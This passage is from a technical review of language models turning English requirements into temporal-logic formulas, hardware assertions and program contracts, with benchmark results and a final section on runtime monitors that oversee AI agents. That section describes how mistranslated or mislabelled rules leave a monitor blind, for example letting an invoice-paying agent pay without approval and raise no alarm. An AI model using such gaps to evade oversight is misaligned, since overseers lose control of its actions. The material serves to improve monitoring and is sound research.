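The same paper introduces STL with a requirement that whenever a car goes faster than 45 m/s, its engine speed "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". Fang and colleagues formalize the second half as F[1,4](rpm < 2700). A single instant below 2700 rpm in that interval satisfies the formula, and nothing in the sentence explains the lower bound of 1. But the English is also unclear, since "remain" suggests G (always) and "within" suggests F (eventually). Perhaps it means that the engine speed should drop below 2700 rpm within four seconds and then stay there.

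### Wrong numbers or wrong structure

*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating errors in the numbers from errors in the temporal structure. Its benchmark, STL-Bench, has 28,880 pairs of sentences and formulas in English and Chinese, about cars, aircraft, robots, factories, power systems and the environment. In 73% of the pairs, the translator has to calculate something, such as converting "half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. The researchers also trained a small model, also called ReasonSTL, that leaves such calculations to ordinary software.

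Each formula received two scores. The first requires the whole formula to match the reference. The second compares only the operator structure, with time bounds, thresholds and signal names masked. The difference between the two scores should be the share of formulas that have the right structure but at least one wrong time bound, threshold or signal name.

| Model | DeepSTL: whole formula | DeepSTL: skeleton | STL-Bench, English: whole formula | STL-Bench, English: skeleton |
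| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonSTL (without calculation tools on DeepSTL) | 81.4% | 82.6% | 51% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 66.9% | 26% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 56.9% | 57.6% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 52.2% | 22% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 17% | 20% |

At face value, the numbers in timed requirements cause little difficulty. When Claude Opus 4.7 got the skeleton right, it also got the contents right 99% of the time on DeepSTL and 93% on STL-Bench.

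The paper's error analysis doesn't fit this. Among 75 wrong formulas by GPT-5.4, 30 contained an unjustified temporal operator, 26 a numerical or unit error, and 26 a problem with a signal name. Some formulas had more than one of these errors. If these groups cover all 75, at least 45 formulas had only wrong numbers or names. Their skeletons should have matched, which would put the skeleton score dozens of points above the other score instead of two. In a further test of a GPT model on the same benchmark, the gap was 11 points. Ye and colleagues describe the skeleton score in two different ways, which may explain the conflict. Number errors are either rare or present in about a third of the failures, depending on which figures are right.

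The automatic scores on STL-Bench are also too low. When people judged 100 formulas by meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53% in English, level with ReasonSTL, which had led by 25 points under automatic scoring. The automatic comparison had marked formulas wrong for harmless differences, such as "rotational_speed" for "rpm". It can also accept wrong formulas, because it allows differences of 0.1 in time bounds. If that means 0.1 seconds, a deadline of 300 milliseconds would count as correct when the requirement is 200 milliseconds.

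Some of the reference formulas are also wrong. One requirement is that a robot arm stay within 5 centimetres of a target. The reference formula allows only 5 millimetres in each direction, so a model that converts the units correctly is marked wrong.

Whether the most common error in the analysis counts as an error depends partly on convention. One rule says what must be true if the current "surges past 75 amperes". The reference writes this condition as current > 75, while GPT-5.4 wrote Rise(current > 75), which is true only at the moment of crossing. "Surges past" does sound like an event, and the same choice between a state and an event complicated the press invariant, but Ye and colleagues call GPT-5.4's version a hallucination. Neither formula, as printed, has an "always" around it.

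One of ReasonSTL's own failures is clearer. An antenna's pitch has to remain below 1.2 degrees throughout a 120-second manoeuvre. Whenever it goes above 0.8 degrees, it has 15 seconds to drop below 0.5:

- Reference: G[0,120](pitch < 1.2 ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15] pitch < 0.5))
- ReasonSTL: G[0,120](pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15] pitch < 0.5)

All five numbers are correct, but the second half of the formula is outside the scope of the G ("always") operator, so it applies only if the pitch exceeds 0.8 degrees at second 0. People make the same mistake with untimed response rules when they leave out the "always".

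### Hardware assertions, counted in clock cycles

Chip designers measure time in clock cycles. About 80% of projects that write rules as assertions use SystemVerilog Assertions, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). In this language, "a |-> b" requires b in the same cycle as a, "a |=> b" requires it in the next cycle, and "##3" adds a delay of three cycles.

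A sentence can raise questions of timing here without containing any number. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, give four LTL formulas for "signal READY holds":

- READY (it is on now)
- X READY (it is on in the next cycle)
- G READY (it stays on for ever)
- READY ↔ X READY (it keeps its present value)

The tool SynthTL uses GPT-4 to split a long specification into a tree of short phrases and translate each one. It was applied to the Arm AMBA AHB bus, a widely used standard for communication between parts of a chip, whose three specifications averaged 449 words. For the controller, the options for individual phrases combined into about 7 × 10¹⁶ candidate formulas. A person checked 96 small translations and corrected 18 formulas and 11 ways of splitting a phrase.

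SynthTL can then search the approved options for a combination that the chip design satisfies. This saves a lot of work, but it biases the result towards formulas that pass. If the person has approved two readings of a phrase and the design has a bug that violates only the stricter one, the search can select the weaker one and leave the bug undetected.

NVIDIA's benchmark *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on single assertions, including 79 that engineers wrote for common circuits and 300 that a program generated at random. A commercial verification tool checked whether each model's assertion was equivalent to the reference. On the engineers' set, GPT-4o did best, with 45.6% of its assertions equivalent. Another 12.6% were "partially" correct, meaning that one assertion implied the other.

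One of those partial successes shows how little the label can mean. The requirement is that after a write to a queue, data is eventually read out ("popped"):

- Reference: wr_push |-> strong(##[0:$] rd_pop)
- GPT-4o: wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop

The symbol $ means "no upper limit". GPT-4o's version starts counting one cycle late, which would matter if data could pass through this queue in the cycle it arrives. Omitting "strong" is a more serious error. Without it, the assertion fails only if some finite recording rules out any future pop, which no recording can do. No chip can therefore violate GPT-4o's assertion, but it earned partial credit because the reference assertion implies it.

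Some errors involved untimed rules. For example, an arbiter must never have any two of the signals *busy*, *hold* and *continued grant* on at the same time, but GPT-4o's formalization only prohibited all three from being on at once.

#### Off by one cycle

*FVRuleLearner* (Wan, Ho and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with newer models and added 1,000 assertions from open-source chip designs. Without examples in the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 60% right on the engineers' set, 53% on the random set and 69% on the new set. The test portions contained only 15, 60 and 200 assertions, respectively.

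The researchers sorted the failures of one baseline by operator. The counts match the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini with three examples. Their own system learns rules about operators from past mistakes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. These totals combine the three sets:

| Operator involved | Baseline failures | With learned rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same-cycle or next-cycle implication | 64 | 10 |
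| Delay of a stated number of cycles or a range | 23 | 9 |
| Other temporal operators | 10 | 6 |
| Ordinary logic | 2 | 2 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 3 |

Models apparently had more trouble choosing between "now" and "next" than writing a longer delay, but these counts are not error rates. An assertion can contain an implication without an explicit delay, and the paper doesn't report how many contained each. The categories also overlap. Because "a |=> b" is the same as "a |-> ##1 b", a one-cycle error can count as an implication error or a delay error. An implication error can also be unrelated to timing. In one FVEval example, GPT-4o wrote |-> where the reference has a plain "and".

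The learned rules cut the failures from 103 to 30. Some of that reduction may come from learning the dataset's conventions, because engineers' sentences often don't specify whether a reaction should occur in the same cycle or the next.

In *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead sorted assertions by nesting depth, with fixed delays first appearing at level 2. The best general-purpose model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote an equivalent assertion in about 65% of its valid outputs at level 2, 53% at level 3 and 45% at level 4. A small model that the researchers trained for the task fell from 97% at level 1 to 62% at level 4. Since accuracy keeps falling past level 2, nesting itself seems to cause errors. At level 4, roughly 30% of the general-purpose models' valid assertions neither implied the reference nor followed from it, so many failures were more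 than timing errors of one clock cycle.

The repair tool in *AssertFix* (2025) uses the code and the recorded signals to classify a wrong assertion as a timing error or a logic error. For a timing error, a language model then steps through the cycles, and for a logic error, the tool rebuilds the condition from the flow of data in the circuit. Counts from such a classifier, broken down by kind of requirement, would be useful evidence about which requirements are hard to formalize.

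*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) reports a higher score for its system, 82.0%, but on a different task, the part of FVEval where a model proposes assertions for a given design. That task counts an assertion as correct if the tool can prove it, and an assertion that nothing can violate is easy to prove.

### Flight control software

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) uses requirements for nine Lockheed Martin control systems, including an autopilot's state machine and an airspeed monitor. In NASA's established method, an engineer rewrites each requirement in FRETish, and a tool called CoCoSim attaches the result to a model of the system. The paper's alternative, SpecVerify, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft a readable specification and turn it into C assertions. A verifier called ESBMC then checks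 these assertions against the program.

SpecVerify reached a "verification accuracy" of 46.5%, about the same as CoCoSim, with fewer false alarms. This figure scores verdicts about programs, which can be right even when an assertion is unfaithful, and a faithful assertion may be too hard for the verifier to check. Earlier tools had proved 12 of the requirements, refuted 17 and left 29 undecided, mostly because the calculations were too complex.

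C has no operator for "within 0.2 seconds", so the model has to track time with extra variables. Wang and colleagues count this as a strength, because such variables can also record past values and count events, which FRETish cannot express directly. But the extra variables also give the model more chances to make mistakes. For the press, with one program step every 10 milliseconds, a counter has to start when somebody hits the button, keep running after they let go, and reset only when the press halts. If the counter is 1 in the step when the button goes down, the assertion must be "counter ≤ 20", because "counter < 20" shortens the deadline by 10 milliseconds. The verifier must also check enough steps, since it can't find a violation of a 20-step deadline if it checks only 15 steps ahead.

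Wang and colleagues found that both good documentation and human checking were still necessary, because models sometimes misread a requirement.

### Whether timed requirements are the hardest

None of these studies tests a model on the same requirement with and without its time bound, so none measures how much the bound itself adds to the difficulty. Scores from different benchmarks allow only a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 66.0% of DeepSTL's timed formulas and translated 67.7% of the random untimed formulas in the study by Bayat and colleagues. GPT-5.4 scored 51.5% and 59.0% on the same two tests. The sentences differ, and the timed test rejects some equivalent formulas that the untimed one would accept. Still, if time bounds made formalization much harder, the gap between the scores would probably be larger. STL-Bench looks much harder, but its sentences also involve unit conversions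 and unfamiliar signal names.

A number can make a sentence easier to translate. "Within 200 milliseconds" is clearer than "as soon as possible", a phrase that the translator tested by Ma and colleagues could not handle. A program can also easily check whether each number in the sentence appears in the formula. This check would catch a dropped deadline, but it would miss the error in the antenna formula, where every number is present.

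Most of the mistakes in the examples involve when the clock starts, which operator the interval is attached to, or the scope of "always", rather than the number itself. Only the start of the clock is specific to timed requirements. A response rule without a deadline already needs the right operators in the right order, so a timed response should be at least as hard as an untimed one with equally clear wording. But it isn't necessarily harder than a precedence rule or an invariant with a scope and two exceptions.

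STL-Bench would suit a direct test of whether timing causes errors, because it stores each formula as a tree with the interval in a separate field. A researcher could delete the interval from the tree and the matching words from the sentence, give both versions of the sentence to the same model, and count how often it gets only the timed one wrong.

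## Invariants and contracts that models write for program code

The C assertions in the flight-control study are written inside a program and refer to its variables. Programmers have long specified software this way, mostly without temporal operators or clocks. These specifications state what must be true at a fixed point in the program, such as when a function returns, so they closely resemble invariants.

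### A contract for one function

Take a function that returns the largest element of a list a with n numbers:

```
best := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > best: best := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return best
```

The *precondition* states what must be true of the input. Here it is n > 0, since an empty list has no largest element. The *postcondition* states what must be true of the result r. Together they form the function's contract. An obvious postcondition is

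∀j < n: r ≥ a[j]

which means that r is at least as large as every element. This is true of the function above, but it is too weak. For the list [3, 7, 5] it accepts 7, but it also accepts 9. The complete postcondition adds that r is in the list:

(∀j < n: r ≥ a[j]) ∧ (∃j < n: r = a[j])

A postcondition can also be too strong. For a function that returns the largest element r of a list, the plausible postcondition "r is greater than every other element" rejects the correct answer for [7, 7].

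Mistakes in a precondition have the opposite effect. The precondition n > 1 is stricter than necessary, which makes the contract too weak because the function can do anything with a one-element list. With no precondition, the contract is too strong because the function would have to return an element of an empty list, which is impossible.

A *loop invariant* is a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of a loop. For this loop it is

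1 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ (∀j < i: best ≥ a[j]) ∧ (∃j < i: best = a[j])

The condition is that *best* is the largest of the first i elements. It is true at the start, when i is 1 and *best* is a[0]. Each pass keeps it true by comparing *best* with the next element. When the loop ends, i equals n and the condition is the postcondition, which completes the proof.

Over execution traces, the contract is an invariant of the form G(returned → postcondition), so it holds vacuously if the function never returns. Without the line i := i + 1, the loop would run forever on any list with two or more elements and still satisfy this formula. The requirement that every call returns is a response property and needs a separate proof.

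### Tests that accept and reject outputs

A contract can be written in many equivalent ways, so benchmarks test which outputs it accepts instead of how it is worded. A good contract accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, applied this idea to postconditions that models had written from programmers' comments, a task they called nl2postcond. The models' postconditions could detect 64 real past bugs in large Java projects, which showed early on that the approach was useful. But a postcondition can catch a bug without being faithful. For example, "at least as large as every element" would catch a function that always returns the first element.

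The usefulness of such a test depends on which wrong outputs it includes. For [3, 7, 5], the wrong answer 4 is of little use because it is smaller than 7 and not in the list, so either half of the postcondition alone would reject it. Testing 9 catches a contract that doesn't require the result to be in the list, and testing 5 catches one that doesn't require it to be at least as large as every element.

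*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, includes wrong outputs that can expose an incomplete postcondition. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list. The postcondition has three parts: the list gets shorter by one, the elements before k stay the same, and the later ones move up by one place. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2 (counting from 0), the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The three wrong answers are [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4], and each violates exactly one part. If a model leaves out any one part, its postcondition will therefore accept one of the wrong answers.

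VERINA's evaluator first tries to prove that the model's contract is equivalent to a reference contract, and uses tests if it can't. The proof attempts rarely established whether the two were equivalent, so a good score mostly means that a contract passed the tests.

OpenAI's o3 had the best results in 2025. In single attempts, it wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but it proved only 4.9% of the programs correct. Postconditions were generally harder than preconditions. Showing models the correct program barely improved their specifications and sometimes made them worse. Proof was by far the weakest skill, even for specialized systems, the best of which proved 11.2% in one attempt. Repeated correction with Lean's error messages raised the top result to 20.1%.

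### Proof against a hidden reference

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems, also in Lean. The model has to write a specification from an English description and then prove it equivalent to a reference specification it did not see while writing. It also has to write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. The best systems of 2025 completed the first part for 3 problems, the second for 14, and both for one.

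A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer models that could search Lean's libraries, run its checker and revise their work:

| Problems solved, out of 161 | Specification proved equivalent | Specification judged valid | Program proved correct | Both proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best results of 2025 | 3 | – | 14 | 1 |
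| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 158 | 104 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 150 | 105 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 | 140 | 77 | 35 |

For the newer models, the specification columns count a success if either of two runs succeeded. Part of the progress since 2025 comes from better tools and more time, as the original test allowed only ten minutes.

The large gap between the first two columns comes mostly from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Four problems, including one of those 80, were impossible to solve because of other fixed parts of the benchmark. Two of the four depended on unsolved questions in mathematics.

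The "judged valid" column is also limited because each model decided whether its own specification was a defensible reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected the judgments by Claude, the strongest model, and found them reliable, but 158 out of 161 is still a self-assigned score.

People and models made different kinds of mistakes. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained slips in Lean's notation. The most common was an "and" where an "if-then" belonged. In the largest-element contract, that slip would give

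∀j: (j < n ∧ r ≥ a[j])

This requires every number j to be smaller than n, which is impossible, so no program can satisfy it. The faulty formula about musicians in the first-order logic study had the reverse problem, an "if-then" in place of an "and". Claude made few errors. Nearly all were about meaning, and most were omitted constraints, like the missing half of the postcondition.

In 13 problems, the reference was sound but the models kept choosing another defensible reading. More than half of the differences Claude recorded in such cases concerned the limits of the input, such as how to handle an empty list. Asking for several readings at once helped little. Claude wrote 290 candidates for the 105 problems where its second run had not produced a match. Only 15 candidates, covering 11 problems, were provably equivalent to the reference.

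A proof that two specifications are equivalent can be worthless. CLEVER counts specifications as equivalent when exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. For example, "Return an element of the list, even if the list is empty" would be equivalent to any other impossible specification. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

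Other 2026 benchmarks go beyond small, self-contained functions or cover other languages. *PostcondBench* (2026) contains 420 Python and Java tasks from 121 real repositories. It scores correctness (whether a postcondition holds for the right program) separately from completeness (whether it catches defects). The five models tested showed a substantial gap between the two scores, which widened as the code became more complex and more dependent on other files. *Spec-Harness* (2026) separates the two in a similar way for Java contracts, including preconditions. The word "complete" can mislead, because a complete postcondition is one that is not too strong in VERINA but not too weak in PostcondBench.

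Sosso and colleagues also mention VeriContest, which uses Rust, and VeriBench, which has models formalize Python programs in Lean. A specification derived from a program may describe what the program does, including its bugs, rather than what someone wanted it to do.

### What a proof checker catches

Writing an invariant can mean finding a loop invariant that makes a proof succeed, or stating what the user wanted. A proof checker catches mistakes only in the first task.

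Suppose a model omits the last part of the loop invariant above, that *best* is one of the elements seen so far. The invariant then doesn't imply that the final result is in the list, so the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models for this reason: "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". But if the model omits the same part from both the loop invariant and the postcondition, the proof succeeds, because the checker verifies only that the result is at least as large as every element.

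*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives a real example, with Claude Opus 4.5 and the verification language Dafny. In several attempts at one function, Dafny verified the code and the model's loop invariant every time, even though some of the postconditions were too weak or too strong. One weak postcondition allowed results below −1.

The researchers used tests to find the mistakes. When Dafny checks code that calls a function, it relies on the function's contract, not the function's code. So Dafny can't verify a test assertion that the largest element of [3, 7, 5] is 7, because the weak postcondition also allows 9. The researchers also added a few statements that should fail, to catch weak preconditions and overly strong postconditions. For instance, if Dafny accepts a call with an empty list, the precondition is missing.

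The CLEVER audit shows how often proofs succeed despite such errors. Claude tried to write and verify programs for all 81 problems with a flawed reference or a flawed supporting definition. It noticed the flaw in 44 of them, but in 34 others it proved a program correct against the flawed specification. Such proofs were more common when the flaw made the specification weaker.

Large-scale use has the same limitation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, call this excellent bug-finding but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications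 and models.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that avoided most of the specification problem. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The formal specifications came from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Software converted the tests automatically, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that the programs would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test can try only a sample of them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing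 had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs. Each program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The same rule applies to an XML reader and an image decoder, so nobody had to translate 123 sets of requirements from English.

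But the rule is partly specific to the library, because people who knew the library chose the test programs, which determine the parts the proof covers. Assertions in the tests could add more library-specific content. Suppose a fuzz test calls the largest-element function on arbitrary non-empty lists. A no-crash proof shows that the function never reads beyond the end of a list, but a function that always returns 0 would also pass. If the test also asserts that the result is in the list and at least as large as every element, the same proof covers the full contract. The news reports don't give how many tests contain such assertions, so the share of library-specific content is unknown.

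Two other proofs in the project were clearly application-specific. One shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950. That standard is written in English, so a person or a model had to formalize it first, and the proof can't show that the formalization is faithful.

For the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers could test this description indirectly by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. The press has no existing controller that behaves correctly, so its engineer can't run this kind of comparison.

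The proofs also don't cover failures caused by multithreading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware. A program can break its own rules without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, or invariants, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A function that should return the largest element but returns 0 has a logic bug, as does a controller that runs a press smoothly with the guard open.

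### Why the results do not transfer to rules about time

The strong results for program code come from two different kinds of invariant. Experts can define "no memory errors" once and reuse the rule for every program, so the proofs provide almost no evidence of how well models formalize English. The CLEVER results do concern English sentences, and they suggest that current models can write a sensible contract for most small functions. But they fall far short of showing that invariants are easy to formalize. "Never moves while the guard is open" is specific to the press, unlike "no memory errors", and the hardest of the 15 requirements in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, the manual override with exceptions, was also an invariant.

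Contracts also have advantages over temporal requirements. The programming language fixes when the conditions apply, before and after the call, so the translator doesn't have to choose between "now", "next" and "eventually". The program's variables already have names and types, and a contract can be tested with a single input and its output.

Tests for the other kinds of requirements are harder to build. No finite recording can violate an unbounded response rule, so the test needs a trace that repeats forever, or a proof. A finite recording can violate a precedence rule, but a short one may miss an error in the formula. For example, a test in which the press starts only once, before the guard is locked, won't reveal a formula that ignores every later start. A test for a deadline must also record when each event happens.

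Being generic helps with some temporal rules as well. Part of memory safety is really a matter of order, since a program may use a piece of memory only after reserving it and before releasing it:

G(use → (¬release S reserve))

This has the same form as the repaired precedence rule for the press. A verifier that records which memory is reserved can check the simpler invariant G(use → reserved), just as a sensor on the bolt turns the press rule into an invariant. Similarly, "every call returns" is a response rule that applies to nearly every function. Deadlines have no such general version, because the 200 milliseconds depend on how fast a hand can reach the press.

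## Using translated rules to oversee AI agents

Formulas like the ones for the press can also govern an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email or a payment system. Specification-based oversight means checking such an agent's behaviour against formal rules. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and the company's policy is "The agent pays an invoice only after a manager approves it". Enforcing this sentence takes four steps:

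1. A person or a language model translates the policy into a formula, here (¬pay) W approve.
2. A labeller reads the log of the agent's actions and decides which atomic propositions are true at each step. A transfer in the bank's records makes *pay* true. An email in which the manager writes "looks fine" may or may not make *approve* true.
3. A monitor, which is an ordinary program, compares the labels with the formula.
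4. If the agent is about to violate the formula, the system blocks the action. If the violation has already happened, the system raises an alarm.

LTL has no variables, so the monitor needs a separate copy of the formula for each invoice.

A translation mistake affects every run until someone corrects the formula, whereas a labelling mistake affects only one. Suppose the translator uses a single *approve* for all invoices instead of a separate copy for each. This formula is too weak because the first approval lifts the ban for good. The agent can then pay every later invoice without asking, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the translator instead writes G(pay → approve), where *approve* is true only at the moment of approval, the formula is too strong. The system blocks any payment that comes even a minute after the approval, and the company will notice on the first day because no supplier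 gets paid.

Omissions tend to make such rules too weak because the monitor permits whatever the formula doesn't forbid. Many access-control systems do the opposite and deny every request that no rule allows. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, used a language model to turn English access rules, such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions", into code with this default. The rules don't cover the order of events, but the tests check for wrongly allowed and wrongly denied requests separately. Of 389 translated rules, 371 compiled. The compiled code passed 98.9% of the tests with requests it should deny and 82.2% of those with requests it should allow.

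The first figure is high largely because the code denies by default, and code that allows nothing passes every denial test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures on the second kind of test to the program that generated the tests. But the same system wrote both the rules and the tests, so if it misreads a sentence, it can produce a wrong rule that passes a wrong test. They plan to separate rule writing from test writing.

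### Violations that a log can show

A monitor can check only a finite log, so it needs three verdicts. The log violates a formula if no continuation could satisfy the formula, and satisfies it if every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe a monitor that reaches these verdicts by rewriting the formula after each step into what the rest of the log must satisfy. Take G(receive → F pay), which requires the agent to pay every invoice it receives. When an invoice arrives, the formula becomes

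F pay ∧ G(receive → F pay)

and when the agent pays, it turns back into the original. It never shrinks to plain "true" or "false", so the monitor never reaches a verdict. The other kinds of rule behave differently:

| Rule | Formula | Can a log violate it? | Can a log satisfy it for good? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant: no payment from a frozen account | G ¬(pay ∧ frozen) | Yes | No |
| Precedence: no payment before approval | (¬pay) W approve | Yes | Yes, once the manager approves |
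| Response: every invoice gets paid | G(receive → F pay) | No | No |
| Timed: every invoice gets paid within 30 days | G(receive → F[0,30 days] pay) | Yes | No |

Alamdari and colleagues introduce their subject with the response rule "If a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid". Their monitor could never report a violation of this rule, but it could list the unpaid invoices, because they remain in the rewritten formula.

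This makes confusing precedence with response especially harmful for monitoring. If the translator overlooks the "only" in the approval policy, the formula becomes G(approve → F pay). The agent can then pay any invoice without approval, and the monitor will never raise an alarm, however long the log.

Enforcing a response rule requires a deadline, which the original sentence may not contain. Adding one makes the formula stronger, and too strong for an author who meant "eventually". The author also has to choose how to measure the deadline. Days suit invoices, but many agent logs only number the agent's steps, and the number of steps depends on how the software divides up the work. Alternatively, the rule can require payment before the agent's session ends, which amounts to reading the formula over a finite trace.

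The deadline can also conflict with other rules. If the manager hasn't approved an invoice after 30 days, the precedence rule forbids the payment and the timed rule demands it. Starting the clock at the approval avoids the conflict:

G(approve → F[0,30 days] pay)

But then an invoice that the manager ignores can stay unpaid forever. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the sentence "every invoice gets paid" doesn't settle the question.

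A system can enforce invariants and precedence rules by blocking any agent action that would violate them. It can't enforce deadlines this way, because missing a deadline is an omission and there is no action to block. It has to remind the agent beforehand, act in its place or call a person.

Even the way a monitor carries on after a verdict can change a rule. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues use a version that restarts the formula after each violation or satisfaction so that it can catch repeated offences. This works for invariants. But consider the precedence rule on the trace

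{approve}; {pay}

When the manager's approval satisfies the formula, the monitor restarts the formula with no record of that approval, so it counts the payment in the next step as a violation. This false alarm disappears if the labeller keeps *approve* true after the manager approves.

### A rulebook of twenty rules

An agent usually has more than one rule. The best model in Newcomb and Ochoa's study wrote a correct formula in 83% of single attempts. If each of 20 rules has a 0.83 chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is

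0.83²⁰ ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. On average, 3.4 of the 20 formulas would be wrong. With a chance of 0.97 per rule, roughly what Claude Opus 5.5 scored on the mine-rover commands, all 20 would be correct about 54% of the time. To make the whole rulebook correct with 95% probability, each rule would need a chance of about 99.7%.

The independence assumption is doubtful. A model that leaves out "always" in one rule may well leave it out in the next, so errors would cluster in some rulebooks and others would have no errors. In the extreme case, where a rulebook's 20 formulas are either all correct or all wrong, the chance of an error-free rulebook is 83%.

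Using one average for all rules causes an error in the other direction, overstating the chance that the whole rulebook is translated correctly. Suppose 18 rules each have a 0.97 chance of being translated correctly and two each have a 0.17 chance, like the manual override with exceptions in Newcomb and Ochoa's study. The average is 0.89, which would suggest a 9.7% chance for the rulebook. The actual chance is 1.7%, so a few awkward permissions can matter more than the average score.

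### Monitors against model judges

A language model can also check the log against the English rules directly, without a formula. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with their own, in which a model only labels the individual steps and the monitor checks the conditions that involve time. They collected logs from agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text-based game or did simple science experiments in a simulated house. The agents had been given the rules but sometimes broke them. The study used seven models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

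The monitors with model-made labels found violations more reliably than the judges did. Even with a small model labelling the steps, a monitor beat the largest models judging on their own. Giving the judges examples of compliance and violation didn't close the gap, and giving them the correct labels for every step didn't reliably help either. So the judges' difficulty was largely in connecting events over time.

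Labels were 98–99% accurate in the science experiments and 87–99% accurate in the kitchen, but only 77–79% accurate for the trucks. How much a wrong label matters depends on the kind of rule. If a labeller wrongly reports a forbidden state in 1% of steps, independently, checking an invariant on a faultless 100-step log has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Under a precedence rule, one false *approve* lifts the ban for the rest of the log, so the check can miss real violations.

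The comparison does not test the translation step. Alamdari and colleagues wrote the formulas for two settings by hand and compiled those for the trucks from an existing planning language. They scored the results against the same monitor with perfect labels. If a formula had been unfaithful, the monitor would still have scored well for following it, and a judge that understood the English correctly would have lost points. The results show that a monitor is better at applying a given formula to a log, but not how the two approaches would compare if a model had translated the rules.

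The choice of rules also favoured monitoring. The study doesn't sort the 36 rules used in the audits by kind, but judging by their wording, 11 are invariants, 9 are precedence rules, 12 limit something to happening at most once, and 4 are responses with a deadline counted in steps. All of them can be violated within a finite log, and none is an unbounded response like the invoice rule. Under one of the deadline rules, the agent may take a knife only if it will cut something within the next four steps. The rule needs a second sentence to explain that a violation counts only at the fourth step.

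#### Longer logs and different wordings

In another test, the models judged artificial logs in which each step mentioned an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. The simplest rule required event A and, at some later step, event B. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer gaps. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps on this rule, but their accuracy fell on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell with more rules per log, up to 20, and more objects per step. The models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may be able to judge longer logs.

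Alamdari and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a rule matters. They took seven temporal patterns and described each one in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached. The logs had 200 steps. The patterns were:

- something always holds
- something never happens
- a response
- a ban between two events
- a ban that lasts from a trigger until another event
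- two nested sequences of events, one short and one long

None of the three wordings, including the precise ones, reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns. This suggests that unclear English did not cause most of the errors, which fits the finding that judges struggled even with correct labels. The study includes no conclusion about which kinds of rule are harder, and its seven patterns cover neither plain precedence nor deadlines.

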